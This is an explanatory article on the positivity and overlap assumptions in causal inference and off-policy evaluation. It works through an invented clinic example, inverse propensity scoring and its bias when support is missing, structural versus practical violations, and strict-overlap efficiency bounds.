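# Positivity and Overlap in Off-Policy Evaluation and Causal Inference

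## What do positivity and overlap mean?

Positivity is an assumption used in causal inference and off-policy evaluation. It holds when every action being studied had a probability above zero in all the cases where the question requires that action. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions such as medical treatments. Off-policy evaluation, a related field in machine learning, uses records produced by one decision rule to estimate how well a different rule would have performed. Both fields use existing data to study what would have happened if someone had taken certain actions more often or in other cases, which works only if the data contain those actions.

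Overlap is the degree to which the groups or rules being compared share the same kinds of cases and the same actions. Positivity is the minimum overlap required for the comparison. Many researchers use the two words as synonyms, and those in machine learning often write "support" instead.

### Potential outcomes and a clinic

A unit (a patient, for example) has one potential outcome for each action it might receive. The potential outcome $Y(a)$ is the outcome the unit would have under action $a$. If 1 stands for treatment and 0 for no treatment, the effect on one patient is $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Nobody can observe this difference, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, therefore describe the estimation of causal effects as, in a sense, a missing-data problem. Analysts usually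 settle for an average over a population, and the most common one is the average treatment effect:

$$\tau = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)].$$

The exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate, here $\tau$, is its estimand.

$D$ is the action the unit actually received, and $Y$ is the outcome that followed. $X$ is the covariates, the unit's characteristics before the action, such as age or diagnosis. The propensity is the probability of an action given the covariates, $P(D=a \mid X=x)$. Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced it as the propensity score for the case of one treatment and one control, and wrote it $e(x)=P(D=1 \mid X=x)$.

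The running example is a small invented clinic. It has two equal-sized groups of patients, A and B, and the group is the only covariate. All patients within a group respond alike. Every untreated patient has an outcome of 0. Treatment raises the outcome by 2 in group A and lowers it by 4 in group B. The clinic treats half of group A. In the "thin" version, it also treats 2% of group B, and in the "empty" version, it treats nobody in group B.

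| Group | Share of patients | $Y(0)$ | $Y(1)$ | Propensity of treatment, thin | Propensity of treatment, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | +2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 50% | 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0 |

The average treatment effect is $\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(-4)=-1$, so treating everybody would do harm on balance. Out of every 100 patients in the thin version, the clinic treats 25 from group A and one from group B. Their mean outcome is $(25\times 2-4)/26\approx 1.77$, against 0 for the untreated. A plain comparison of treated and untreated patients therefore has the wrong sign, because nearly all the treated patients come from the group that benefits.

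### The three assumptions

Getting from the observed outcomes to $\tau$ usually takes three assumptions, which Hernán and Robins (2024), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, call identifiability conditions.

The first is consistency, meaning that if $D=a$, then $Y=Y(a)$. A treated patient's recorded outcome is thus their potential outcome under treatment. Consistency can fail if "treatment" covers several procedures with different results, or if one patient's outcome depends on what another patient receives, as could happen when the two compete for resources.

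The second is exchangeability, which other authors call unconfoundedness or ignorability:

$$Y(a) \perp D \mid X.$$

Exchangeability means that, among patients with the same covariates, the action a patient received carries no information about the patient's potential outcomes. In an example from Hernán and Robins, it fails because doctors prefer to transplant hearts into non-smokers and the study does not record smoking. Transplant recipients would then have better prospects, with or without the operation, than other patients with the same recorded covariates. No data set can confirm exchangeability, since $Y(a)$ is missing for every patient who did not receive $a$.

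The third is positivity:

$$P(D=a \mid X=x)>0 \quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } P(X=x)>0.$$

For the average treatment effect, this must hold for both actions, so $e(x)$ must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Results about precision often rely on strict overlap, which the Oxford course notes *Causal assumptions* define as propensities keeping a fixed margin from 0 and 1. Positivity is required only for the covariates needed for exchangeability. Hernán and Robins point out that if eye colour neither predicts the outcome nor influenced the choice of treatment, there is no need to check whether blue-eyed patients had a chance of a transplant.

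A randomized experiment guarantees exchangeability and positivity by design because the experimenter sets the propensities, but an observational study guarantees neither. Rosenbaum and Rubin combined the two conditions under the name "strongly ignorable" treatment assignment, though Ding (2023) notes in *A First Course in Causal Inference* that the modern literature often states them separately. There is good reason to separate them, since exchangeability requires enough covariates to account for how people came to receive the treatment, while positivity requires that some randomness in treatment remain once those covariates are fixed.

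### From potential outcomes to observable averages

The three assumptions turn $E[Y(a)]$, an average of partly missing quantities, into an average of observable ones. For covariates with finitely many values the derivation takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(a)] &= \sum_x E[Y(a)\mid X=x]\,P(X=x) &&(1)\\
&= \sum_x E[Y(a)\mid D=a, X=x]\,P(X=x) &&(2)\\
&= \sum_x E[Y\mid D=a, X=x]\,P(X=x). &&(3)
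\end{aligned}
$$

Line (1) is the law of total expectation. It expresses the population mean as the average of the group means, weighted by group size, and requires no assumptions about treatment.

Line (2) replaces the mean of $Y(a)$ over a whole group by its mean over those members who received $a$. Exchangeability makes the two means equal. Positivity ensures that the second mean exists at all, which is easiest to see by writing it out:

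$$E[Y(a)\mid D=a,X=x]=\frac{E[\,Y(a)\,\mathbf 1\{D=a\}\mid X=x\,]}{P(D=a\mid X=x)},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{D=a\}$ equals 1 for units that received $a$ and 0 for the rest. If nobody with covariates $x$ can receive $a$, the right-hand side is 0/0. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, locate the role of the assumption at this same step, as do Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* The latter add that a covariate value which never occurs in the population is harmless, since its term in the sum has weight zero.

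Line (3) uses consistency to replace $Y(a)$ by the recorded outcome $Y$. Everything on the right is now a feature of the observed data.

In the thin clinic, the formula gives $E[Y(1)]=\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(-4)=-1$. Since $E[Y(0)]=0$, the average treatment effect is correctly −1. The 2% propensity does not appear in this calculation. With unlimited data, a propensity of 0.02 works as well as one of 0.5, but in finite samples a small propensity makes the estimate noisier. In the empty clinic, the term for treated patients in group B is undefined, so the derivation stops at line (2).

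An estimand is identified when the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine its value, so the three assumptions identify $\tau$ in the thin clinic. Epidemiologists call the calculation in line (3) standardization. It is also the simplest case of the g-formula, which James Robins introduced in 1986 in work on mortality studies with sustained exposures.

### The same problem with policies and rewards

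Recommender systems, search engines and voice assistants generate data with the same gap. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) describes such systems as contextual bandits. For each request, the system receives a context $x$, such as a user profile and a query, selects an action $a$, such as a product to recommend, and receives a reward $r$, such as a click or a purchase. The log holds no rewards for products the system did not show.

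A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each action a probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ in each context. The logging policy $\pi_0$ chose the actions in the data. The target policy $\pi$ is the one whose average reward the analyst wants to know:

$$V(\pi)=E_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big],$$

where $\mu(x,a)$ is the mean reward of action $a$ in context $x$.

Contexts in off-policy evaluation correspond to covariates in causal inference, rewards to outcomes, and $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ to the propensity. The average treatment effect is the value of the policy "treat everybody" minus the value of "treat nobody". In practice, engineers can run a logging policy that depends only on the recorded context and chance, and can store its probabilities, so exchangeability holds by construction and the propensities don't need to be estimated. In nonrandomized studies, by contrast, Rosenbaum and Rubin note that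 the propensity score is almost always unknown.

A common way to estimate $V(\pi)$ is to reweight the log until it resembles data from the target policy. The importance weight of a logged action is the target policy's probability for it divided by the logging policy's. The IPS estimator (for inverse propensity scoring) averages the weighted rewards over the $n$ records:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i .$$

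The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals $V(\pi)$, if $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid x)>0$. The proof is short. Every record has the same expected contribution, so one record is enough. Only actions with $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$ can appear in the log, and each appears with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$. Hence

$$
\begin{aligned}
E\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,r\Big]
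&=E_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0}\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mu(x,a)\Big]\\
&=E_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big]\\
&=E_x\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big]=V(\pi).
\end{aligned}
$$

The logging probabilities cancel in the second line. The third line extends the sum to all actions. Positivity justifies this step because any action that the log cannot contain also has probability zero under the target policy, so its term is zero. The proof also relies implicitly on consistency and exchangeability, which allow the mean reward in the log, $\mu(x,a)$, to be used as the mean reward that the target policy would obtain from the same action. The proof assumes that the propensities are known. If they are estimated, the estimator is generally no longer exactly unbiased.

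In the clinic, let the target policy be "treat everybody" and suppose the thin version has 10,000 patients. The clinic treats 2,500 patients in group A, each with weight $1/0.5=2$, and 100 patients in group B, each with weight $1/0.02=50$. Untreated patients have weight zero. The estimate is

$$\frac{2{,}500\times 2\times 2+100\times 50\times(-4)}{10{,}000}=\frac{10{,}000-20{,}000}{10{,}000}=-1,$$

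which is correct, although 100 patients are standing in for 5,000. In the empty version the last line of the proof fails and the estimator is biased.

Inverse probability weighting predates its use on logged decisions. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) proposed it in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* for surveys that sample people with unequal probabilities. According to Ding, Paul Rosenbaum introduced it to observational studies of causal effects in 1987.

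Weighting and standardization are mathematically equivalent when positivity holds and both use the same population quantities. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with 20 imaginary heart patients. Of the 13 who received a transplant, 7 died, compared with 3 of the 7 who did not, so the transplant looks harmful. But doctors gave transplants to 9 of the 12 patients in critical condition and only 4 of the other 8. Among the transplant recipients, 6 of the 9 critical patients and 1 of the 4 others died. Weighting these deaths by 12/9 and 8/4 gives 8 and 2, or an estimated 10 deaths if all 20 patients had received a transplant. The same calculation for the untreated patients also gives 10, and so does standardization, so after adjustment the transplant makes no difference to mortality.

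### Where the condition is needed

The proof required support only for actions that the target policy might take. Sachdeva and colleagues define "full support" this way, and *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) calls the same requirement "weak positivity". For doses and other continuous actions, *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) states the requirement as absolute continuity, which means that any set of doses with probability zero in the data must also have probability zero under the new policy.

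Whether a data set is adequate therefore depends on the question. The policy "treat group A and leave group B untreated" has value $\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(0)=1$, and the empty clinic's data identify this value because the clinic treated patients in A and left patients in B untreated. The data fail to identify the value only for policies that treat someone in group B.

The requirement is much stricter when an algorithm searches for a good policy by scoring candidates with the IPS estimator. As Sachdeva and colleagues explain, the logging policy must then have full support for every candidate. Neural-network policies commonly end in a softmax, a function that gives every action a probability above zero. If the candidates are policies of this kind, the logging policy has to try every action in every context. Sachdeva and colleagues consider this infeasible in many real systems.

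A change of population can also relax the condition. The average effect on the treated is the mean of $Y(1)-Y(0)$ among the units that received the treatment:

$$\tau_T=E[Y\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=1].$$

Consistency gives the first term directly from the data. The second is the mean outcome that treated patients would have had without treatment, and estimating it takes untreated patients with the same covariates:

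$$E[Y(0)\mid D=1]=\sum_x E[Y\mid D=0,X=x]\,P(X=x\mid D=1).$$

Ding shows that the one-sided condition $e(x)<1$ is enough here, together with exchangeability for $Y(0)$ alone. Groups with $e(x)=0$ contain no treated patients, so they drop out of the sum.

Both versions of the clinic satisfy the one-sided condition. In the thin version, the effect on the treated is about +1.77, which matches the plain comparison only because every untreated outcome is 0. In the empty version, all treated patients belong to group A, and the effect on them is +2. This is correct for the people the clinic treats, but the average effect in the whole population could still be −1.

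## Why is the value of a never-taken action unidentified?

Two worlds can produce exactly the same data and still differ in what a never-taken action would have achieved. World 1 is the empty clinic as described so far, where treatment would lower the outcome in group B by 4. World 2 is the same clinic, except that treatment would raise that outcome by 4.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients in group A (25% of records) | +2 | +2 |
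| Untreated patients in group A (25% of records) | 0 | 0 |
| Untreated patients in group B (50% of records) | 0 | 0 |
| $Y(1)$ in group B (never recorded) | −4 | +4 |
| $E[Y(1)]$ | −1 | +3 |

The clinic's records can only contain the first three rows, which are the same in both worlds. Treating everyone is, on balance, harmful in world 1 and beneficial in world 2.

### The general argument

The same construction works whenever positivity fails. Suppose a group with covariates $x_0$ makes up a positive share of the population but never receives action $a$. From any such world where consistency and exchangeability hold, we can build a second world by adding a constant $k$ to $Y(a)$ for every unit in the group and changing nothing else.

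No unit in the group receives $a$, so no recorded outcome changes and consistency still holds. Exchangeability also holds, because adding the same constant to $Y(a)$ for everyone in the group cannot make $Y(a)$ depend on the action received. The two worlds therefore satisfy the same assumptions and have the same distribution of observed data, but $E[Y(a)]$ differs between them by $k\,P(X=x_0)$. No formula that uses only the observed data can give the correct value in both. Because $k$ can be any number, the data are compatible with every value of $E[Y(a)]$, unless the outcome has known limits.

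This is the standard way to prove that an effect is unidentified. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) describes it as finding two versions of the causal model with the same observed distribution but different effects. In *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) prove that, roughly, the average treatment effect is identified if and only if any two candidate worlds with different mean outcomes for an action also differ in their covariate distributions or in the records they would produce. An assumption that rules out one world from each pair violating this condition can therefore restore identification without overlap. Cai and colleagues show this for regression discontinuity designs, in which a cutoff on some score determines who gets the treatment.

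### Why more data do not help

The mean of $Y(1)$ in group B is defined in both worlds, as −4 in one and +4 in the other. Only the mean outcome among treated patients in group B is undefined. Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, similarly distinguish a causal effect, which is well defined whether or not positivity holds, from the formula for computing it, which may contain undefined terms.

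A larger sample helps in the thin clinic because it contains more treated members of group B, but the empty clinic has none at any sample size. There, any estimator has the same distribution in worlds 1 and 2 because it receives the same data. The true means are 4 apart, so the estimator's average absolute error must be at least 2 in one of the two worlds, regardless of sample size.

### The bias of the IPS estimator

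When support is missing, standardization produces a visible 0/0. The IPS estimator still returns a number because it divides by the probability of the action that was actually taken, which, as Hernán and Robins note, can never be zero.

Sachdeva and colleagues derive how far off the number is. Write $\mathcal U(x)$ for the unsupported actions in context $x$, those with $\pi_0(a\mid x)=0$. The earlier proof that IPS is unbiased still holds up to its second line, which sums over the supported actions only. The true value $V(\pi)$ sums over all actions, and subtracting it leaves

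$$\text{bias}=-E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in\,\mathcal U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big],$$

which is minus the expected reward that the target policy would collect from unsupported actions. The sample size does not appear in the formula. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, conclude that logged data alone generally cannot remove a large gap of this kind, and propose trying the missing actions online.

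The gap is widest when the logging policy is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in a given context, or when an action is new and absent from the log. In *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026) treat these as harder cases than ordinary missing support and use logs from other sources, such as other hospitals, to cover them.

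For "treat everybody" in the empty clinic, the unsupported part is the treatment of group B, which contributes $\tfrac12(-4)=-2$ to the true value. IPS omits this contribution, so it converges to 1 instead of the true value of −1, a bias of +2.

### Why the zero point matters

Suppose the clinic adds 10 to every outcome, as it might when switching to a different health score. Treated patients in group A then score 12, and group B would score 6 under treatment, so the true mean is $\tfrac12(12)+\tfrac12(6)=9$. IPS converges to $\tfrac12(12)=6$. The error changes from +2 to −3, even though the patients and the treatment are the same.

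This happens because leaving an action out of a sum is the same as giving it a reward of zero. Sachdeva and colleagues describe IPS as "inherently imputing reward 0". Whether zero is an optimistic or pessimistic guess depends on where the reward scale starts.

The distortion also affects comparisons. On the new scale, the mean without treatment is 10, and IPS estimates it correctly because both groups contain untreated patients. The estimated average treatment effect is $6-10=-4$ on the new scale, but it was $1-0=+1$ on the old one. The true effect is −1 on both. Hernán and Robins explain that such a contrast has no causal interpretation, since one of its terms covers only group A and the other covers both groups.

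An algorithm that chooses the policy with the highest IPS score can therefore choose a different one when the scale shifts. "Treat group A only" has full support in the empty clinic, so its score is correct on every scale.

| Added to every outcome | True value, treat A only | True value, treat everybody | IPS, treat everybody | Choice by IPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | Treat everybody |
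| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Tie |
| +10 | 11 | 9 | 6 | Treat A only |

Treating only group A is better by 2 in every row.

### Learning a bad policy from unlimited data

Theorem 1 of Sachdeva and colleagues gives a worst case for this kind of learning. It uses the support divergence of a policy, which is the average probability that the policy places on unsupported actions:

$$\mathcal D(\pi\mid\pi_0)=E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in\,\mathcal U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\Big].$$

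For "treat everybody" in the empty clinic it is ½. Let $\Pi$ be a set of candidate policies that includes the logging policy, and let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. According to the theorem, there are rewards for which a learner that maximizes the IPS score can, even with infinite data, choose a policy that falls short of the best candidate by at least

$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathcal D(\pi\mid\pi_0).$$

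The proof constructs such rewards. Every supported action pays $r_{\min}$ and every unsupported action pays $r_{\max}$. Writing $\mathcal D$ for the divergence of a policy $\pi$, its true value and its expected score are

$$V(\pi)=r_{\min}+(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\mathcal D,\qquad E[\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)]=r_{\min}(1-\mathcal D).$$

The best policy is the one with the largest divergence. But if $r_{\min}$ is positive, the score is highest for policies with no divergence, such as the logging policy, whose true value is only $r_{\min}$. If $r_{\min}=0$, all the scores are zero and the learner may still choose the logging policy. The bound is the difference in true value between the best policy and the logging policy.

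This proof needs $r_{\min}\ge 0$. If no reward is above zero, the proof works with the rewards swapped, so that supported actions have reward $r_{\max}$ and unsupported ones have reward $r_{\min}$. The learner then chooses the policy with the largest divergence, which is now the worst. If rewards can be positive or negative, neither construction reaches the full bound. A loss of $r_{\max}$ times the largest divergence is still possible, because the supported actions can all give zero reward, which leaves the learner with a tie between all policies.

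Sachdeva and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the mirror case, where rewards lie between −1 and 0. A good policy has value −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose the bad policy places 0.6 of its probability on unsupported actions with reward −1. IPS omits their −0.6 contribution, so it scores the bad policy at −0.1. The good policy gets the same score if it has full support. With slightly more probability on such actions, the bad policy scores higher. One badly supported candidate in $\Pi$ is enough to cause this. The usual remedies for noisy weights do not help because the problem is bias, not variance.

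Sachdeva and colleagues also saw the effect of the zero point in experiments. They built logs from an image-classification data set and a set of credit-card transactions, and removed support for any action whose logging probability fell below 0.01. Policies trained with plain IPS got worse as more actions lost support, and shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 made them much worse still. IPS in effect scores a missing action as zero, which is the worst possible reward on the original scale, so the learner avoids it, but the best possible reward on the shifted scale.

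### When a causal graph can replace positivity

In the two-worlds argument, $Y(a)$ could change freely in the group that never receives $a$. Some background knowledge rules out such changes. A causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects, can express this knowledge. A missing arrow represents the assumption that one variable does not directly affect another.

Researchers who work with such graphs often assume strict positivity, which means that every combination of values of the observed variables has a probability above zero. Hwang and colleagues find that the condition that can replace it depends on the formula used to compute the effect. For standardization, which this literature calls back-door adjustment, that condition is ordinary positivity.

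Even this condition can hold for one set of covariates and fail for another. Suppose that a patient's district influences treatment and affects the outcome only through treatment and the stage of the disease, and that stage does not itself influence treatment. Adjusting for either district or stage then removes the confounding. If one of three districts never offers the treatment, adjusting for district fails. But if every stage occurs in every district, some patients at each stage are treated, and adjusting for stage works. Hwang and colleagues construct a distribution with this structure. The graph rules out a second world in which treatment works differently in the untreated district for patients at the same stage.

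The front-door formula goes further. It applies when the action affects the outcome only through an observed intermediate variable $M$, and nothing other than the action influences both $M$ and the outcome:

$$E[Y(a)]=\sum_m P(M=m\mid D=a)\sum_{a'}E[Y\mid D=a',M=m]\,P(D=a').$$

It is sufficient here that the action $a$ occurs somewhere in the population and that every value of $M$ that can follow $a$ also occurs under each of the other actions people receive. The action need not occur in every group. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, one of three equally common groups never receives the action, so adjusting for group fails, but the front-door formula works.

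A modified version of the empty clinic example shows how this is possible. Suppose treatment affects the outcome only through a blood marker, which is high in 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients in both groups. When the marker is high, the outcome is +2 in group A and −4 in group B. When it is low, the outcome is 0 in both groups. The true mean under treatment is $0.8\times\tfrac12(2-4)=-0.8$.

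The clinic still treats half of group A and none of group B, so 25% of all patients get the treatment. Treated patients with a high marker average +2. Untreated patients with a high marker are one-third group A and two-thirds group B, and average $\tfrac13(2)+\tfrac23(-4)=-2$. The inner sum for a high marker is $0.25\times2+0.75\times(-2)=-1$, and for a low marker it is 0. The formula gives $0.8\times(-1)=-0.8$, which is correct. The missing information comes from untreated patients in group B whose marker is high anyway. Using it requires assuming that treatment would raise the marker in group B just as it does in group A, which cannot be checked with these data.

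If the conditions on $M$ fail, identification can fail again. Hwang and colleagues describe two front-door models in which $M=1$ never occurs together with action 0. The models generate identical data, but if someone set $M$ to 1, action 0 and outcome 1 would occur together with probability 0.1 in one model and 0.4 in the other.

To find the right conditions for more complicated graphs, Hwang and colleagues go through each formula's derivation and record what every step requires. Many of these derivations use do-calculus, three rules for rewriting statements about interventions as statements about observed data. Each rule has its own requirement that certain events have positive probability, and together these requirements are sufficient for the final formula. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) shows that the rules can give wrong results without a positivity assumption.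 Nobody has yet found which conditions are necessary in general, and *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

Knowing the causal graph is not enough to identify the effect of an action that nobody in the population ever receives. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, prove that if the assumptions allow an action to have probability zero overall, its effect on any variable downstream of it in the graph is unidentified. They construct two models in which the action never occurs and which differ only in how the next variable along the path would respond to it.

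## Was the action impossible, or only unobserved?

In the clinic example, the propensities for group B were known to be 2% in the thin version and 0 in the empty one. An analyst usually has only a sample, and a sample with no treated members of group B could come from either clinic. If a sample from the thin clinic includes 50 patients from group B, there is a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) that none of them were treated.

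A structural violation is a failure of positivity in the population, where some units cannot receive the action under the process that generated the data. A practical violation is a gap in the sample, where some units could have received the action but few or none did. A structural violation leaves a gap in every sample that includes the affected units, but a gap in one sample does not imply a structural violation.

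The names for the two kinds of violation vary. *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2021) uses "structural" and "practical", while Zivich and colleagues write "deterministic" and "stochastic". Chatton and colleagues use "practical" for violations with a structural cause and "near violations" for gaps due to chance, so it helps to check which meaning an author intends.

### An empty cell with two explanations

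Zivich and colleagues give an invented sample of 246 people, with two yes-or-no covariates, $V$ and $W$.

| Group | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| $V=1$, $W=1$ | 17 | 50 |
| $V=1$, $W=0$ | 38 | 26 |
| $V=0$, $W=1$ | 75 | 25 |
| $V=0$, $W=0$ | 15 | 0 |

Zivich and colleagues describe two populations that could have produced a sample in which all 15 people with $V=0$ and $W=0$ were treated. In the first, such people cannot go untreated. In the second, each has a 1% chance of going untreated. All 15 would then be treated $0.99^{15}\approx 86\%$ of the time, so this sample is what one should expect from the second population, although Zivich and colleagues call it "unlucky". The empty untreated cell is almost as likely in the second population as in the first, and is therefore hardly any evidence for either. Even an 18% chance of going untreated would leave the cell empty about one time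 in twenty.

A larger sample makes a rare untreated person easier to find, but it cannot prove that going untreated was impossible. If each person in a group has a 1% chance of being untreated, the group needs 299 people to have a 95% probability of including at least one untreated person. If all 299 were treated, the chance could still be 0.1%, or zero. To decide between these two explanations, the analyst needs outside knowledge, such as biology, eligibility rules or the date a treatment became available.

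### Where impossibility begins

Zivich and colleagues give the example of the average effect of pregnancy on cardiovascular outcomes among everyone living in the United States. Many of these people cannot become pregnant, so the violation is clearly structural. Another example is the effect of penicillin in a population that includes people allergic to it. Hospitals sometimes give allergic patients the drug by mistake, so their probability of receiving it is above zero. Zivich and colleagues are still willing to call this a structural violation. Their definition of positivity requires the propensity to be at least some positive number $\epsilon$, and they rely on subject knowledge to judge whether such mistakes are common enough, or the comparison interesting enough, to study.

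Exchangeability is also a problem. Patients who receive a contraindicated drug by mistake may be unusual, for example because they arrived unconscious and without records. If so, their outcomes are a poor guide to those of other allergic patients, however many mistakes the data contain.

Rules and dates can rule out a treatment, just as biology can. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, notes that under current guidelines patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compared two multiple sclerosis drugs, natalizumab and fingolimod. In one analysis, the researchers deliberately included patients from before fingolimod was available, when the probability of receiving it was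 zero. Of the alternative analyses they tried, this one gave the result furthest from their main result.

A study's design can also create a structural violation. *Causal inference with staggered entries and effects that change over calendar time* (Gasparollo and Stensrud, 2026) considers studies that people join at different dates but that end for everyone on the same date. Suppose the study ends at time 2 and the researchers want to know survival two periods after entry. Remaining under observation for the second period works like an action here, and its probability is zero for anyone who joins at time 1 and survives the first period. If risks change over calendar time, the analyst must adjust for entry date to preserve exchangeability, but doing so violates positivity. Recruiting more people by the same end date does not help. The analyst has to assume something about risks after the study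 ended, and Gasparollo and Stensrud propose calculating how large a change in those risks would cancel the estimated effect.

Chatton and colleagues attribute structural violations to an ill-defined target population, perhaps one that lacks an exclusion criterion, and write that no statistical procedure can fix these violations. This explanation fits the pregnancy example well but late entrants less well, since their two-year survival is worth knowing and a longer study would have recorded it. It also fits less well when a recommender system never shows a product, since engineers could change the policy.

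### Strict overlap and the efficiency bound

When an action is possible but rare, the difficulty is one of estimation. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, write the fixed margin of strict overlap as a constant $\eta$ between 0 and ½:

$$\eta\le e(X)\le 1-\eta \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The margin matters because of the semiparametric efficiency bound, which is the smallest large-sample variance that a regular estimator can achieve without assuming a particular form for the outcomes or propensities. Regular estimators are, roughly, those whose large-sample behaviour is stable under very small changes in the true distribution. With $n$ observations, the bound for the average treatment effect is

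$$\frac1n\,E\left[\frac{\operatorname{var}(Y(1)\mid X)}{e(X)}+\frac{\operatorname{var}(Y(0)\mid X)}{1-e(X)}+(\tau(X)-\tau)^2\right],$$

where $\tau(X)$ is the average effect among units with covariates $X$. The propensity appears in the denominator because it determines how many observations there are to average out the noise. If only one patient in 50 receives treatment, the noise in treated outcomes counts 50 times.

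In the original clinic, all patients in a group respond alike, so the noise terms are zero and a single treated patient from group B would be enough. Suppose instead that outcomes vary around each group's mean with variance 1. For 10,000 patients, the bound then implies these standard errors:

| Propensity in group B | Treated patients expected in group B | Smallest standard error |
|---|---|---|
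| 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.036 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.060 |
| 0.002 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 0.0002 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last row is optimistic because the bound is a large-sample approximation and 37% of such samples would contain no treated patient from group B.

Reported standard errors can hide this imprecision. Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, studied how HIV mutations affect response to the drug lopinavir, using 401 changes of treatment. One mutation was present in only about four cases (1%). A weighting estimator estimated its effect on viral load as 1.29 (on a log scale), while a doubly robust estimator, which combines an outcome model with a weighted correction, gave 2.85. Both had a reported standard error of 0.14. When Porter re-estimated the standard errors by repeatedly resampling the data, they rose to 1.17 and 2.77, so the data provided almost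 no information about the mutation's effect. For a mutation present in 25% of cases, the two estimates were 0.66 and 0.65, and resampling did not change the conclusion.

### Identified, but only at a slower rate

All four versions of the clinic in the table satisfy strict overlap. With finitely many covariate values, positivity guarantees strict overlap, since we can set $\eta$ using the propensity closest to 0 or 1. With a continuous covariate, propensities can come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a single covariate that is normally distributed among both the treated and the untreated. Unless the two distributions are identical, strict overlap fails, because far out in a tail nearly everyone belongs to one group.

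*Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation* (Khan and Tamer, 2010) shows that when identification depends on weights that can be arbitrarily large, the data may identify an effect that no regular estimator recovers at the usual root-$n$ rate. At that rate, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as much data halves it. The achievable rate depends on how quickly the propensities approach zero compared with how many units have such propensities. In practice, estimates can be unstable and have large standard errors.

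An invented case shows how this happens. Suppose the severity of a disease, $x$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the propensity of treatment is $x^2/2$. Every patient with $x>0$ might receive treatment, so the data identify the average effect. But the average of $1/e(x)$ is infinite, and so is the efficiency bound. In a sample of $n$ patients, the expected number of treated patients with severity below $\delta$ is

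$$n\int_0^{\delta}\frac{x^2}{2}\,dx=\frac{n\delta^3}{6}.$$

For $\delta=n^{-1/3}$, the expected number of treated patients with severity below $\delta$ is one-sixth, so about 85% of samples have none. In a sample of one million, the patients below $\delta$ are the mildest 1%, or 10,000 people.

The two-worlds argument applies to these patients in most samples. Suppose treatment lowers their outcomes by 4 in one world and raises them by 4 in the other. The average effects then differ by 0.08, and most samples of a million patients contain no data that could distinguish the two worlds. With 10,000 patients, the same calculation applies to the mildest 4.6%, and the difference is 0.37. A hundred times more data therefore reduces the ambiguity by a factor of only 4.6, whereas the root-$n$ rate would reduce it by a factor of 10.

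Estimators can still achieve the usual rate without strict overlap. If the propensity were $\sqrt{x}/2$, it would still come arbitrarily close to zero, but the average of $1/e(x)$ would be 4 and the treated term in the bound would stay finite for outcomes with bounded variance. D'Amour and colleagues explain that strict overlap is necessary for a uniform guarantee, which covers every distribution the assumptions allow, but that weaker overlap can be enough if the analyst makes assumptions about the outcomes. As with ordinary positivity, the average effect on the treated requires only the upper limit, $e(X)\le 1-\eta$.

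### Which responses suit which violation

Zivich and colleagues describe structural violations as a problem of identifiability and practical violations as a problem of estimability. So any remedy for a structural violation also works for a practical one, but some remedies for practical violations don't work for structural ones.

| Response | Structural violation | Practical violation |
|---|---|---|
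| Collect more data from the same process | Does not help | Helps if the covariates have few possible values |
| Fill the gap with a statistical model | Requires extrapolating to units that cannot receive the action | Works if the model is correct |
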